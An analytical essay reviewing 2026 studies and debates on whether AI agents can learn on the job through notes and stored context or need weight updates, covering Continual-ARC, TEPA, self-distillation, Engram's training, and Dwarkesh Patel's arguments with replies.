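The worst mistakes came from values that were right on one level and wrong on the next. One game reverses the direction of a control between levels, and in all three runs with Opus 5 the agent kept using the old direction. In two of the runs, the agent then rewrote its script so that it had to supply the direction each time. On the next level it tried both directions and had the answer within a few moves. In the third run, the agent just changed the value, and the new value was wrong one level later. A script for the monthly report could fail in the same way if the agent typed October's exchange rate into it. The script would run without an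 error in November but give wrong revenue figures. Making the rate a required input would prevent this.

Wu and colleagues think that only code allows this repair. I disagree, because the sentence "The direction changes between levels, so test it first" would work too. The agents never wrote that sentence, which may mean that writing code prompts them to separate what varies from what doesn't. We can't tell from this study whether code is the better form of memory overall, because every agent in the seven runs had both code and prose, as well as the log.

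### When a note goes out of date

A company changes too. If the finance chief leaves and the successor trusts the regional margin but distrusts the customer count, an agent whose old note says to check the margin will check the wrong figure. An agent without notes would at least have no reason to check the margin over the count.

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of harm in simulations where a program chooses a tool for each job and remembers which one worked. Later, the right tool changes without warning. *Append-only* memory keeps every record in use, while TEPA, the system they propose, counts the evidence for and against each record. When recent results contradict a record, TEPA moves it to an archive that the program doesn't retrieve from.

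| Success after the change | Append-only memory | No memory | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | 21% | 31% | 95% |
| Tools working on real files | 20% | 30% | 95% |
| User preferences | 14% | 84% | 87% |

Notes can therefore make an agent perform worse than it would without them. Suppose the agent retrieves an outdated note 80 per cent of the time, follows it half of those times, and each time fails a task it would otherwise have completed. This lowers its success rate by 40 percentage points. If its other notes add only 25 points, notes lower its success rate by 15 points overall.

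These figures come from fixed programs, not language models, so they show how the harm arises but not how often it would occur at work. A language model might notice that two notes disagree and choose the newer one. Zhou and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, in a separate test with changing facts. It answered 58 per cent of questions correctly when its memory kept every version, and 89 per cent when each new fact replaced the old one. TEPA also scored 89 per cent, so overwriting the old entry is enough for plain facts. But when an answer depended on a chain of facts, TEPA scored only 4 per cent.

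Overwriting notes is also risky if the agent has to summarise them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) compares notes that a model writes in one go from all its past attempts with notes that it updates batch by batch, and reports that useful notes become faulty as the model keeps updating them. The movement limit that the ARC-AGI-3 agent "confirmed" shows how this can happen, since a summary may keep a claim but drop the doubt that came with it. An agent is safer if it revises its notes but keeps the original log, as Claude did with the landmark.

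### Which failures have become rarer

A company could find out whether its agent fails at writing, finding or applying notes by removing one difficulty at a time. It could first put the agent's own note directly into the prompt. If the agent then succeeds, it had failed to find the note. If it still fails, the company could have an experienced colleague correct the note. If the agent succeeds with the corrected note, it had written a poor one, and if it fails again, it can't apply a good one.

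No study here made all of these comparisons, but the experiments with successive Claude models suggest that failures of writing have fallen the most. Between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5, the notes on the database went from untested guesses to rules with evidence, and the notes on the game went from hundreds of files to nine. The newer models seem to have better judgment about what to record.

Newer models are also much more likely to open their notes before answering. Sonnet 4.6 did so less than half the time, and its score nearly doubled when it was told to read them first and to test its guesses explicitly. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times out of ten unprompted. Finding the right passage among 350,000 files is harder than opening a small folder. Even Opus 5, with both search and a wiki, missed 39 per cent of the criteria on that task. Developers can load the most important notes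 automatically, but not many of them. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, and its documentation warns that Claude follows long instruction files less reliably, according to 机器之心.

There is less evidence of progress in applying notes, particularly in recognising when a note no longer fits. The Opus 5 runs reused some code from one ARC-AGI-3 level on another, while Opus 4.7 and the much smaller Qwen model reused none. In one game, Qwen turned an adjustable step size back into a fixed one. But all three Opus 5 agents assumed that a control would work as it had on the previous level. They recovered because they could see at once from the game that they were wrong. A finance chief who reads the report once a month would take much longer to alert an agent to a mistake.

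## Tests that compare notes with further training

Agents in tests of note-taking keep the same weights, so those tests can't show what further training would have added. Several experiments from 2026 compare notes with further training more directly. Good notes did about as well as training on kinds of task that an agent had met before. Training did better on new kinds of task, although that result comes from one small model solving puzzles.

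### How Continual-ARC charges for feedback

Lenton and colleagues designed Continual-ARC so that systems that keep notes and systems that change their weights face the same grid puzzles and the same scoring. The hidden rules keep coming back with new grids, after gaps of up to 141 puzzles. Each puzzle goes as follows:

1. The system sees an input grid and a label that identifies the rule without describing it.
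2. It may submit an answer, and hears only whether the answer is right. A wrong answer costs 1 point.
3. It may ask for a demonstration, which is another input grid with its correct output. That also costs 1 point.
4. The puzzle ends with a right answer or an eighth wrong one. Failure costs the whole budget of 16 points, even if the system asked for few demonstrations.
5. The system hears the final verdict and can then save whatever it likes. The next puzzle opens a new session.

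The score compares this spending with that of the copy whose memory the researchers wipe. Suppose the final test had only three puzzles:

| Puzzle | Copy with wiped memory | System with its memory |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 demonstrations, 1 wrong answer: 4 | Right at once: 0 |
| Second | 2 demonstrations, 2 wrong answers: 4 | 1 demonstration: 1 |
| Third | Never solved: 16 | 3 demonstrations, 4 wrong answers: 7 |
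| Total | 24 | 8 |

The share saved is (24 − 8) / 24, or 0.67. More than half of the saving comes from the third puzzle, because a failure adds so much to the total. A system can therefore score well by learning to avoid failures as well as by remembering rules.

### What notes saved and what training saved

Most of the tests used two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. These are the shares they saved in the final tests, with 95 per cent intervals. If an interval includes zero, the result could easily be due to chance.

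| What the system kept | Model | Old rules, new grids | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever notes the agent chose to save | Qwen | −0.01 [−0.04, 0.03] | −0.01 [−0.05, 0.03] |
| Whatever notes the agent chose to save | GLM | 0.12 [−0.03, 0.27] | 0.00 [−0.11, 0.10] |
| Notes, with guidance to keep one checked program per rule | Qwen | 0.03 [−0.08, 0.13] | −0.01 [−0.05, 0.03] |
| Notes, with guidance to keep one checked program per rule | GLM | 0.74 [0.64, 0.84] | 0.07 [−0.02, 0.16] |
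| Every file that GLM had saved, placed in the prompt | Qwen | 0.64 [0.55, 0.72] | 0.02 [−0.03, 0.07] |
| Weights trained on GLM's replies | Qwen | 0.57 [0.48, 0.67] | 0.29 [0.23, 0.35] |

On their own, the agents did worse on old rules than a simple program that stored every demonstration and showed it again for free. That program saved 0.37 with Qwen and 0.44 with GLM.

GLM mostly had trouble finding its notes. It had written down a rule in words for all 25 kinds of puzzle, but the harness listed only six notes at the start of a session, and chose them before GLM saw which puzzle it had. The list included the relevant note in only 40 of the 154 cases where GLM already had one. GLM used about 11 per cent of its budget when the note was listed and 24 per cent when it was not. In the same harness, another model, GPT-6 Luna, never saved anything where later sessions could see it, although the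 instructions explained how.

The guidance was to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, save it, and run it when the rule appeared again. This raised GLM's saving on old rules to 0.74. Kimi K3.1 Pro, tested on harder puzzles with similar guidance, had a saving of 0.66 on old rules and no measurable saving on new ones.

For the last row of the table, the researchers changed Qwen's weights while it worked through the 200 puzzles:

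1. Qwen plays, and the software records each moment when it has to choose what to do.
2. GLM, which has read a page of expert advice on playing, writes what it would do at each of those moments, with its reasoning.
3. The software trains an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to Qwen, to make Qwen more likely to reply as GLM did. Qwen never sees the page of advice.
4. Qwen plays on with the new adapter, and the cycle repeats.

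GLM's replies came to 21.3 million tokens, 162 times as much text as fits in Qwen's context window.

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because the same model taught Qwen in both. GLM's 71 files, about 89,000 tokens, helped Qwen as much as training did on old rules, but only training helped on new ones. The researchers also had GLM write Qwen a letter with whatever would help most on future puzzles, including unfamiliar ones. With the letter in its prompt, Qwen did slightly worse on new rules than the wiped copy.

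This leaves open whether someone could have put the lesson into words. The letter was 1,784 tokens long, and the training used about 12,000 times as much text.

### What the trained model had learned

Some of Qwen's improvement on puzzles with new rules came from learning to operate the harness. Before training, it solved 31 of 100 such puzzles without the harness but only 18 with it, often because the software couldn't read its reply. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it must have learned something about the puzzles too.

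Two other comparisons give a rough idea of how much. Qwen used about 73 per cent of its budget on new rules without the harness and 60 per cent with the harness and training, which puts the saving at about 0.17 instead of 0.29. Giving the untrained Qwen the page of advice that GLM had read saved 0.09 [0.05, 0.14] on new rules, and training saved a further 0.19 [0.13, 0.26].

The page of advice shows that text can help with unfamiliar puzzles if it describes how to approach them, not just how to solve particular ones. This effect does not appear in the main table because the wiped copy gets the same instructions as the system it is compared with, so the score measures only what the system stored for itself. After three full runs and many repeats of the test, Lenton and colleagues found that GLM's own notes also helped a little, saving 0.08 [0.03, 0.12] on new rules.

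The rules share operations such as filling cells and moving shapes, so notes in the form of a library of small programs for these operations might have helped more with new rules. When the researchers told GLM to build such a library, it saved 75 functions, but 21 of its 25 programs just called a function containing the whole solution to one kind of puzzle. Only one function was called by two programs. The researchers then gave GLM the 131 functions used to build the old rules, but it used them in fewer than a tenth of the puzzles and saved nothing.

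However, GLM had little room to improve, because it already solved about 94 per cent of the puzzles with new rules and spent mostly on demonstrations, which no library can replace. The researchers trained only Qwen, so we don't know how much training would add to a strong model.

The training also relied on copying a stronger model. When the researchers rewarded Qwen only for winning, its learning stalled after a few early wins. A company that already uses the best available model has no stronger one to copy, though it could use corrections from its staff. The puzzles also have definite answers, unlike the choice of a lead item for the board.

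### Which method suits which kind of change

In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers compared eight ways of updating another small model, Qwen3-8B, as its work changed. The main kinds were:

- *prompting*, in which software rewrites the model's instructions after each stage
- *self-distillation*, in which the model trains on targets that it generated itself, here from its state at the previous stage
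- *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely
- *context compression*, which stores what a text contains as a small set of numbers

| What changes | Test | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kind of work | Using tools, then financial questions, then biology | Self-distillation finished at or above its starting level on all three | One prompting method gained almost 40 points on finance and lost nearly all of it during the biology stage |
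| Some of the facts | Monthly versions of Wikipedia | Prompting learned the most new facts; reinforcement learning learned fewer but kept the old ones better | Self-distillation's score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
| A weak pattern, slowly | Predicting share prices from companies' annual reports, year by year | Self-distillation and one form of compression did best on later years | Prompting and reinforcement learning got worse on later years |
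| The results of the agent's own actions | Chains of steps in an email program | Both a written playbook and training helped | Success fell as the chains got longer |

Self-distillation probably handles changed facts poorly because it pulls the model towards its earlier answers, which preserves old abilities but also old facts that are now wrong.

The paper concludes that prompting alone is not enough for most kinds of change. For facts, I think this is too strong, because the prompting methods had to fit everything into one block of instructions. The software that rewrote those instructions was also not rewarded for preserving facts that hadn't changed. An agent that keeps its notes in separate files can change one and leave the rest alone.

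Another experiment suggests that looking facts up works at least as well as training. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, trained a model on articles about natural disasters that happened after its original training. With their best method, the model got every detail right on 89 per cent of questions. Without the further training, it got 91 per cent when given the right article. On questions that used the new facts indirectly, it scored 98 per cent with the training and 100 per cent with the article. But the researchers always supplied the right article, which an agent at work would have to find.

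The share-price test is closer to a test of judgment, because there is little to learn from any one report and the useful pattern shows up only over many. Prompting produced notes with general advice about financial analysis, which didn't help with predictions for later years. The analyst's sense of what matters to a board might be a similar skill, but share prices are so hard to predict that a poor result here is weak evidence about easier judgments.

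In the email test, a playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Training on a stronger agent's successful runs raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from zero to 40.0 per cent. Because the models differed, we can't tell which method is better, but the second result shows that a small model can gain a lot from training on examples of tasks it previously could not do at all.

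### Training a model to use its notes

An agent also has to use its notes well. In one Continual-ARC test, Qwen could use programs that GLM had written, but it opened the right one in only 7 of the last 50 puzzles. With guidance on where to look, it did so in 30. When the researchers ran the program themselves, it gave the right answer in 27 of those 30 cases, but Qwen solved only 17. In two cases, Qwen copied the grid into the program incorrectly.

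Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) describes an attempt to improve this by training. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's business is putting a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Engram used three collections of files: about 100 million tokens from an invented law firm, the sales data of an invented office-supplies business, and its own internal documents. Claude models wrote notes on the files, and software improved the instructions for using the notes. Engram then used reinforcement learning to train a different model, either Qwen 3.8 27B or GLM-5.3-Flash. The model answered practice questions using the notes and the original files, and earned a reward for accuracy minus a penalty for cost. The notes, files and instructions stayed the same, so only the weights changed.

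Accuracy on new questions about the same files rose by 7 to 20 percentage points. The trained models also did better than leading general models that had the same notes.

Since the model had the same information before and after training, the improvement suggests that using notes is a skill. The model has to select the right note and determine whether it is enough or the original needs checking. In one of Engram's illustrations, a new engineer asks which set-up instructions to follow. The notes show that a newer document has replaced only part of an older one, so the agent has to open the newer file and keep the parts of the old procedure that still apply. A rule such as "check the date" would not be enough to identify those parts.

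Training may also have helped by putting some facts about the law firm into the weights, since the practice questions were about the same collection as the test questions. But a model trained on the first version of the notes still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits. If it had mainly memorised the notes, its advantage should have shrunk as they changed. Engram concludes that the model learned general strategies.

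If so, a developer could teach an agent this skill before it starts work at any company, and then keep its weights fixed. Anthropic found that successive Claude models became much more likely to open their notes, which fits this idea. Training for one company may still be affordable. Engram puts the cost at 5 to 30 per cent of the cost of building the notes, and says that savings from cheaper answers recover it within days.

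### How much a model forgets

Weight updates also bring the risk of catastrophic forgetting, and in 2026 much of the work on this problem concerned self-distillation. Shenfeld and colleagues use one model in two roles:

1. As the teacher, the model sees a question and an expert's answer to it.
2. As the student, it sees only the question and writes its own answer.
3. At each word of that answer, the software compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the possible next words.
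4. It adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

A standard measure of the difference is

$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\ln\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

where *p* is the student's probability for each possible next word *w* and *q* is the teacher's. Suppose the student is about to count trial accounts as customers with probability 0.8 and to leave them out with probability 0.2. The teacher has just read a correct report, so its probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. Then *D* = 0.8 ln 8 + 0.2 ln 0.22, or about 1.36. It falls to zero once the student does without the report what the teacher does with it. In practice, the researchers got better results with the roles of *p* and *q* reversed.

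Self-distillation is the closest thing here to the second stage of Anderson's theory, in which a person stops needing to recall an instruction. In one test, the model chose the right software tool for all requests when it could see an expert's answer, but for only 42 per cent without it. Self-distillation trains the model to keep as much of that improvement as possible when it can't see the answer.

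When the researchers used self-distillation to teach a model three skills in turn, it kept the earlier ones while learning the next. Ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the expert's answers directly, made it lose each skill as it began learning another. But self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation, did worse than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, and still caused some forgetting.

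Later results are less encouraging. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a related method called SDPO balanced learning a coding task against forgetting better than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite when they trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With SDPO, the model's mathematics score rose from 33 to 56 per cent, then fell back to 34 by the end. Its tool-use score was 49 per cent before any training and 10 per cent at the end. With GRPO, its mathematics score reached only 45 per cent, but it finished above its starting score in every subject.

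Both findings may be right, since damage that is small after one task could build up over four. An agent that learned from its daily work would need many updates, so the four-task sequence is more relevant to it.

Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, did 1,200 training runs to find out why such studies disagree. One reason is how fast the teacher changes. Some methods keep it fixed, and others update it as the student learns. Faster updates helped up to a point and then did harm. That point varied with the task and the model, so two studies could reach opposite conclusions about the same update speed.

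They also tried tasks that contradict what a model already does, such as arithmetic in base nine. On these tasks, the student learned much more from answers written by the teacher than from corrections to its own answers. A model working for a company whose first quarter starts in July has to make a similar, smaller adjustment. Across the five tasks, models usually learned the most from ordinary fine-tuning but also forgot more. With most kinds of self-distillation, they forgot less for the amount they learned. The models had 3 and 7 billion weights, so larger ones may behave differently.

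### One company's data and many companies' users

Lenton and colleagues found no measurable forgetting in the Qwen model they trained, because each round of training included all the earlier puzzles. A company could do the same if it kept its agent's past work, but it might not have enough of that work.

With one user's puzzles, only 25 of 177 rounds of training changed the adapter, and in the rest there was nothing more to learn. The share saved on new rules rose from 0.29 with one user to 0.40 with two. With four users it was 0.39, or 0.46 after the researchers retrained the model on all the data at once. More varied experience therefore seems to have helped with unfamiliar puzzles. The run with one user cost about $1,250 for 200 puzzles.

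Pooling many companies' work would supply more data, but Lenton and colleagues warn that what a system learns from one user could reach another, a risk they did not measure. Giving each company its own adapter would keep the data apart, but each adapter would be trained on only one company's work. The company would also have to train a new adapter whenever it moved to a newer model, but it could keep using its notes.

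## What people who use agents at work report, and how they explain it

Researchers can score an agent's answers to puzzles and database questions, but much office work has no agreed right answer. Most of the evidence about such work comes from people who have tried using agents for it. The best-known account is by Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks agents can't do whole jobs because their weights don't change as they work. Others blame the same failures on missing documents or a poor set-up.

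### Transcripts, clips and essays

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel describes spending over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help make the show. He wanted models to rewrite automatic transcripts so that they read well and to pick out clips to post online. Sometimes he wrote an essay with a model, one passage at a time. Patel gave the models five out of ten, even though these are short tasks that start and end with text and so should suit a language model.

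A human editor might start no better than a model but would improve. Patel says people are useful mainly because they can "build up context, interrogate their own failures", and get a little more efficient as they practise. He found no way to give a model general feedback that lasted, so he kept hiring people. He guessed that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He would have bet at even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

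Patel treats building up context and improving with practice as one ability. His examples suggest different causes.

| What Patel reported | What seems to be missing | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A model's suggestions for an essay were bad for about four paragraphs, became good after Patel rewrote them, and were bad again in the next session | Mostly context, since a few examples were enough | Start the next session with the old rewrites in the prompt |
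| Claude Code replaced a long session with a summary, then undid an improvement that had been hard to find | Context: the summary left out the reason for the improvement | Write the reason next to the code |
| Models were mediocre at choosing clips | Unclear | Supply past clips, the editors' reasons and the audience's response |
| Human editors noticed many small things and became extremely good | Probably both | Have an editor write a handover file for a new one |

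Patel doesn't report making any of these checks. The essay example is the most informative. Four rewritten paragraphs are unlikely to have taught the model to write, so it probably already had the ability and lacked examples of what Patel wanted. The rewrites may also have shown preferences he couldn't have put into words, but a file can still store the rewrites.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, calls this a "Skill Issue", gamers' slang for a failure that is the player's own fault. Mowshowitz suggests loading a set of past rewrites at the start of each session, and putting the reason for an improvement in a code comment, where Claude would see it before changing anything. These are the first two checks in the table, but Mowshowitz hadn't tried them either and didn't know whether the comment would work. Mowshowitz adds that a hundred hours is little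 compared with the years schools and employers spend training a person.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who replied to the essay, thinks a little further training would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but no company has made this easy. On this view, the weights need to change, but no scientific breakthrough is necessary. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting after very few cases. AI models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each case, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree that are shrinking.

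### Teaching the saxophone by letter

In his best-known argument, Patel compares teaching a model to teaching a child the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads these instructions and tries to play Charlie Parker. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the instructions for the next one. Patel says that nobody could learn to play this way, but that users have no other way to teach a model.

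In August 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he strengthened the claim. In this version the students write the notes themselves, and he says that even an endless line of them could never write anything that would let the next student play well on the first try.

The saxophone comparison assumes that whoever reads the notes is a beginner. A beginner surely needs practice, which improves control of the breath, lips and fingers in ways that instructions can't, as it improved H.M.'s tracing of a star in a mirror. For many office tasks, a better comparison would be an experienced saxophonist joining an unfamiliar band, and the model that wrote well after four paragraphs was more like this player than like the child. Notes on the songs, the keys and the bandleader's dislike of long solos would help the player a great deal on the first night, though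 they might not be enough to anticipate the drummer.

How well the comparison fits therefore depends on what the model can already do. Patel applies it to both "skills and knowledge" at work, although notes convey knowledge better than skills.

Mowshowitz doubts the comparison for other reasons. An agent can look things up in millions of tokens of text, write its own programs and pass parts of the job to other agents. The user can also start the same agent from the same state as many times as necessary. Mowshowitz is confident that he could, with enough work, write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. But the program would replace the skill instead of passing it on, much as a catalogue can replace a warehouseman's memory. This works if somebody can specify and check the result, which is harder for a clip that people should enjoy.

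A direct test would be to improve the notes after every attempt and see whether results level off below what practice achieves. Continual-ARC ran a test close to this one with a small model. Notes fell short of training, but only on unfamiliar kinds of puzzle.

### A biologist's slides

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist. The biologist had been looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said image classification is a textbook problem and training a model to do it would be easy. Patel objects that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job contains many small tasks like this.

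This argument is about whether a tool saves more time than it takes to build. If a classifier for one laboratory's slides takes 40 hours to build and saves ten minutes a day, the laboratory needs 240 working days, or about a year, to recover those hours, and it may have changed its methods by then. A new technician learns the same thing from a few words of feedback.

Patel says most jobs need "company and context specific skills". The biologist's judgment could well be such a skill, since it applies to one laboratory and may be hard to explain. However, as with chick-sexing, a short explanation might replace much of the practice. The biologist could write down how to recognise a false macrophage, add 20 labelled images, and give the file to a model that has never seen the laboratory's slides. If the model then did as well as a trained technician, that would show it had lacked only context.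 Patel doesn't mention anyone trying this.

One reader replied that thousands of agents working together could notice which skills they lacked, collect the data and do the training themselves. They might need a thousand times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies at work they could still learn faster. This would reduce the cost of each classifier, provided that many workplaces have similar tasks. The reader conceded that it wouldn't work for winning a war, because the agents can't practise on a thousand wars.

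### Whether other jobs have anything like a codebase

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive when an AI would be able to pick up what a video editor learns in six months. Patel now rated the models at about seven out of ten for choosing clips, but he still hired people because the models didn't improve with feedback.

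Amodei answered that an AI with full control of a computer could watch the earlier interviews, study the edit history, read viewers' comments, question Patel and his staff, and then do the job. On this account, most of what the editor learns is context that already exists in records or in people's heads. Amodei thought the missing skill was reliable computer use, which an AI could learn before it started the job. His hunch for the timing was one to three years.

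Amodei then said that users of Claude Code seldom complain that it is unfamiliar with their *codebase*, the collection of files that make up a program. Patel replied that a codebase is a memory outside the model, and that he didn't know how many other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view, arguing that if a new engineer needs six months to understand code that a model only has to read, the model can get from its context window what the engineer learned on the job.

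The two agree that agents do well where work leaves a full written record, but they disagree about how many jobs leave one or could be made to. A codebase is an unusually complete record, and an agent can run the program to check what it does. Past board reports are less complete because they contain the charts the analyst kept, but not the ones the finance chief rejected or the reasons for rejecting them. A company could start recording those reasons, though this would take some effort.

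Snorkel AI quotes Asawa, of Continual Learning Bench, as saying that a coding agent explores the codebase again in every session, whereas a person has a rough picture of it after one or two tasks. An agent that rereads the files may still get the right answer, so this is evidence of wasted effort more than of failure.

To test Amodei's claim, a company could remove the comments, documents and history from a copy of its codebase, then compare agents working on both versions with engineers who know the program well. Amodei gave less formal evidence, saying that some Anthropic engineers no longer write code themselves and that the company couldn't keep releasing models so quickly if the tools were slowing it down. Patel mentioned a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but were about 20 per cent less productive. The tools have improved a lot since then, but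 the study shows that people can misjudge how much AI helps them. Patel's own scores out of ten could be wrong for the same reason.

### Returning what agents learn to the weights

In June 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gave reasons to think that developers will need to update models' weights from daily work. He first set out the case against his view, which is that they may never need to if six months of work fit into a context window and models get better at learning from what they read.

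One reason is the computer memory that a long context takes up. With Llama 3 70B, an older model, every token in the context window needs about 320 kilobytes. At that rate, the 3.8 million tokens in an analyst's eight weeks would need about 1.2 terabytes. Training stores far less per token:

$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\ \text{weights}\times 16\ \text{bits}}{15\times10^{12}\ \text{training tokens}}\approx 0.075\ \text{bits per token}$$

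That is about 35 million times less. Patel acknowledges that newer designs can shrink the memory a context needs. The argument also applies only to text the model has loaded. The analyst's eight weeks would take about 15 megabytes as plain text on a disk, and an agent can open only the pages it needs.

He also thinks compression helps people form general ideas, and notes that some people with near-perfect recall struggle with abstractions. He considers it a waste that millions of sessions of real work do nothing to improve the model.

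But Patel accepts that updating the weights takes much more data than a person needs. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, is one of the few products that keep learning from use. It handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns the same task from all of them, predicting which edits programmers will accept. No single employer could supply that much data about its own work. Patel therefore hopes that self-distillation will help models learn more from each session. He also suggests that a model could build simulations of its work and practise in them, which he calls "dreaming". Unlike the dreaming that Anthropic tested, this would change the weights. He imagines that by the end of 2027 an agent might work with someone for a week, get a thumbs up, and then train on what it learned.

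Patel also lists what an agent needs to learn in a particular workplace, including how the organisation is structured, how to work with its systems and people, and what usually goes wrong. Much of this is context, and a company could write down a good part of it. He doubts that a model can "accumulate new skills by passing yourself notes", but that doubt about skills is not a reason to train facts such as the organisation chart into the model's weights. Working well with particular colleagues supports his argument better, because it may take practice as well as facts about them.

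### Better documents and newer models

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks the field worries too much about the problem. In early 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quoted his prediction that scaling up today's systems will produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free".

Some people have worked out how an agent might learn on the job without updates to its model's weights. The agent keeps a short set of notes that it always loads, and longer documents that it opens when it needs them. When the developer releases a better model, the company gives the new model the same files. The new model is more skilled, and it can also rewrite the old notes more concisely.

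The space for notes needn't fill up quickly. If a company reserves 400,000 tokens of the context window for them and the agent adds 2,000 a day, the space will last 200 working days. Several new models may come out in that time. Anthropic's experiments give this plan some support, since its newer models kept shorter and better-tested notes than its older ones.

However, unlimited room for notes might not be enough for an agent to improve beyond its first day on the job. Some commentators argue that memory and skill are separate problems. An agent could remember everything that had ever happened at a company and still do the company's more unusual tasks poorly, because it might need training on exactly those tasks. New models improve mainly at what their developers train them to do, which doesn't include preparing one particular company's board report.

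The plan would work for the report if choosing the lead item is a general skill that the agent applies to local facts, but not if each board takes its own practice to learn. A company could check by giving two successive models the same complete record of past reports and the board's reactions. If the newer model chose better lead items, the older one had been limited by its general skill. If both did worse than the company's own experienced analyst, the company could give the record to an equally experienced analyst from elsewhere. If that analyst also did worse than the company's own, something important is missing from the record. Nobody in this dispute reports such a comparison.

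### A company that let its agents search old transcripts

The software company Nori has spent many months testing one form of memory, a product that lets coding agents search the transcripts of past sessions. Nori expected the transcripts to contain valuable information about what users wanted and which approaches had failed. Its founder, theahura (2026), reports in *Agentics* that searching them brought "zero performance benefit" on software tasks when agents had other context, and may have made the agents worse. This result counted against Nori's product, so the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

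Nori's agents already had good documents. Each code change came with an explanation and updated documentation, which agents were instructed to read before starting work. According to theahura, an agent had therefore already written down most of what was useful in a session, so searching the transcript mainly turned up what it had chosen to leave out.

This needn't contradict Kumar's report in favour of searching raw logs, which are more valuable to an agent with little else to read.

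Nori's result suggests that the transcripts could have added little to what its agents already had, but it doesn't show that the agents had all the context they needed. One reader described an online marketplace where staff corrected dozens of listings by hand before anyone fixed the software. The record of the fix might mention only one of those listings, and a later agent would then give that listing too much weight. Experience like this, spread among several colleagues, may not appear in the code or the agent's transcripts.

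The post gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how much room for improvement there was. An engineer at Nori could rerun the tasks that agents failed, adding the missing facts one at a time. The agents lacked context if a few added sentences were enough for most of the tasks, and skill if they still failed with every relevant fact.

Nori also found that its agents were bad at maintaining their notes. In thousands of sessions, theahura never saw an agent remove anything from its stored context. Every week the company's agents review its code changes, messages and documents and propose edits to its skill files. A person has to approve each edit, and the company accepts fewer than 20 per cent. According to the post, the rest would have made the model worse, but the staff rejected those edits without testing them, and some might have been harmless or even useful. The company could test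 this by applying rejected edits for half of its agents. Still, the low acceptance rate suggests that the agents lacked judgment about what was worth recording. The models in Anthropic's later experiments did correct wrong notes, though most of those tests were smaller and tidier than work with a company's files.

Anthropic has a much larger deployment. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites METR, an evaluation organisation that spent three months inside the company. METR concluded that Anthropic was progressing on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February.

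Better notes and tools may explain the change between February and August, but so may the stronger Claude models that Anthropic was bringing in over the same period. Running February's model with August's files, and August's model with February's files, would help separate the two causes.

### Superintelligence by 2030, but no video editor yet

Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He had seen how quickly AI progressed in mathematics, where people can check the answers, and thought AI research had enough measurable goals for something similar to happen there. AI researchers could then make years of progress in a single year.

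Patel's view of on-the-job learning has changed much less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers a reader who asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. He says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. GPT-6, he says, can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, "but it can't be my video editor".

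He has changed his mind about whether AI could overcome this limit by doing research. In December 2025 he thought it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build a human-like learner. He now expects automated research to lead to AI that is as generally capable as people. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in reply to the June 2025 essay, giving even odds that AI would learn on the job like a person by the end of 2028.

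Patel's team uses an agent to support its human video editor, according to a paid sponsor's message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). When the editor posts a rough cut of an interview, the agent opens the transcript, matches Patel's notes to the moments they refer to, and works from a stored file. An advertisement is poor evidence of how well this works, but the agent seems mostly to look things up, while a person still edits the video.

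That doesn't explain why the agent can't do the editing. To find out, Patel could give the same file of past cuts, comments and reasons to the agent and to an experienced editor who has never worked on the show. If the new editor also did badly at first, the regular editor must know or be able to do something that a newcomer can't learn from the file. If the new editor did well and the agent did badly, the agent would lack a skill that editors bring from earlier jobs, and its inability to learn on this job would not be the main problem.
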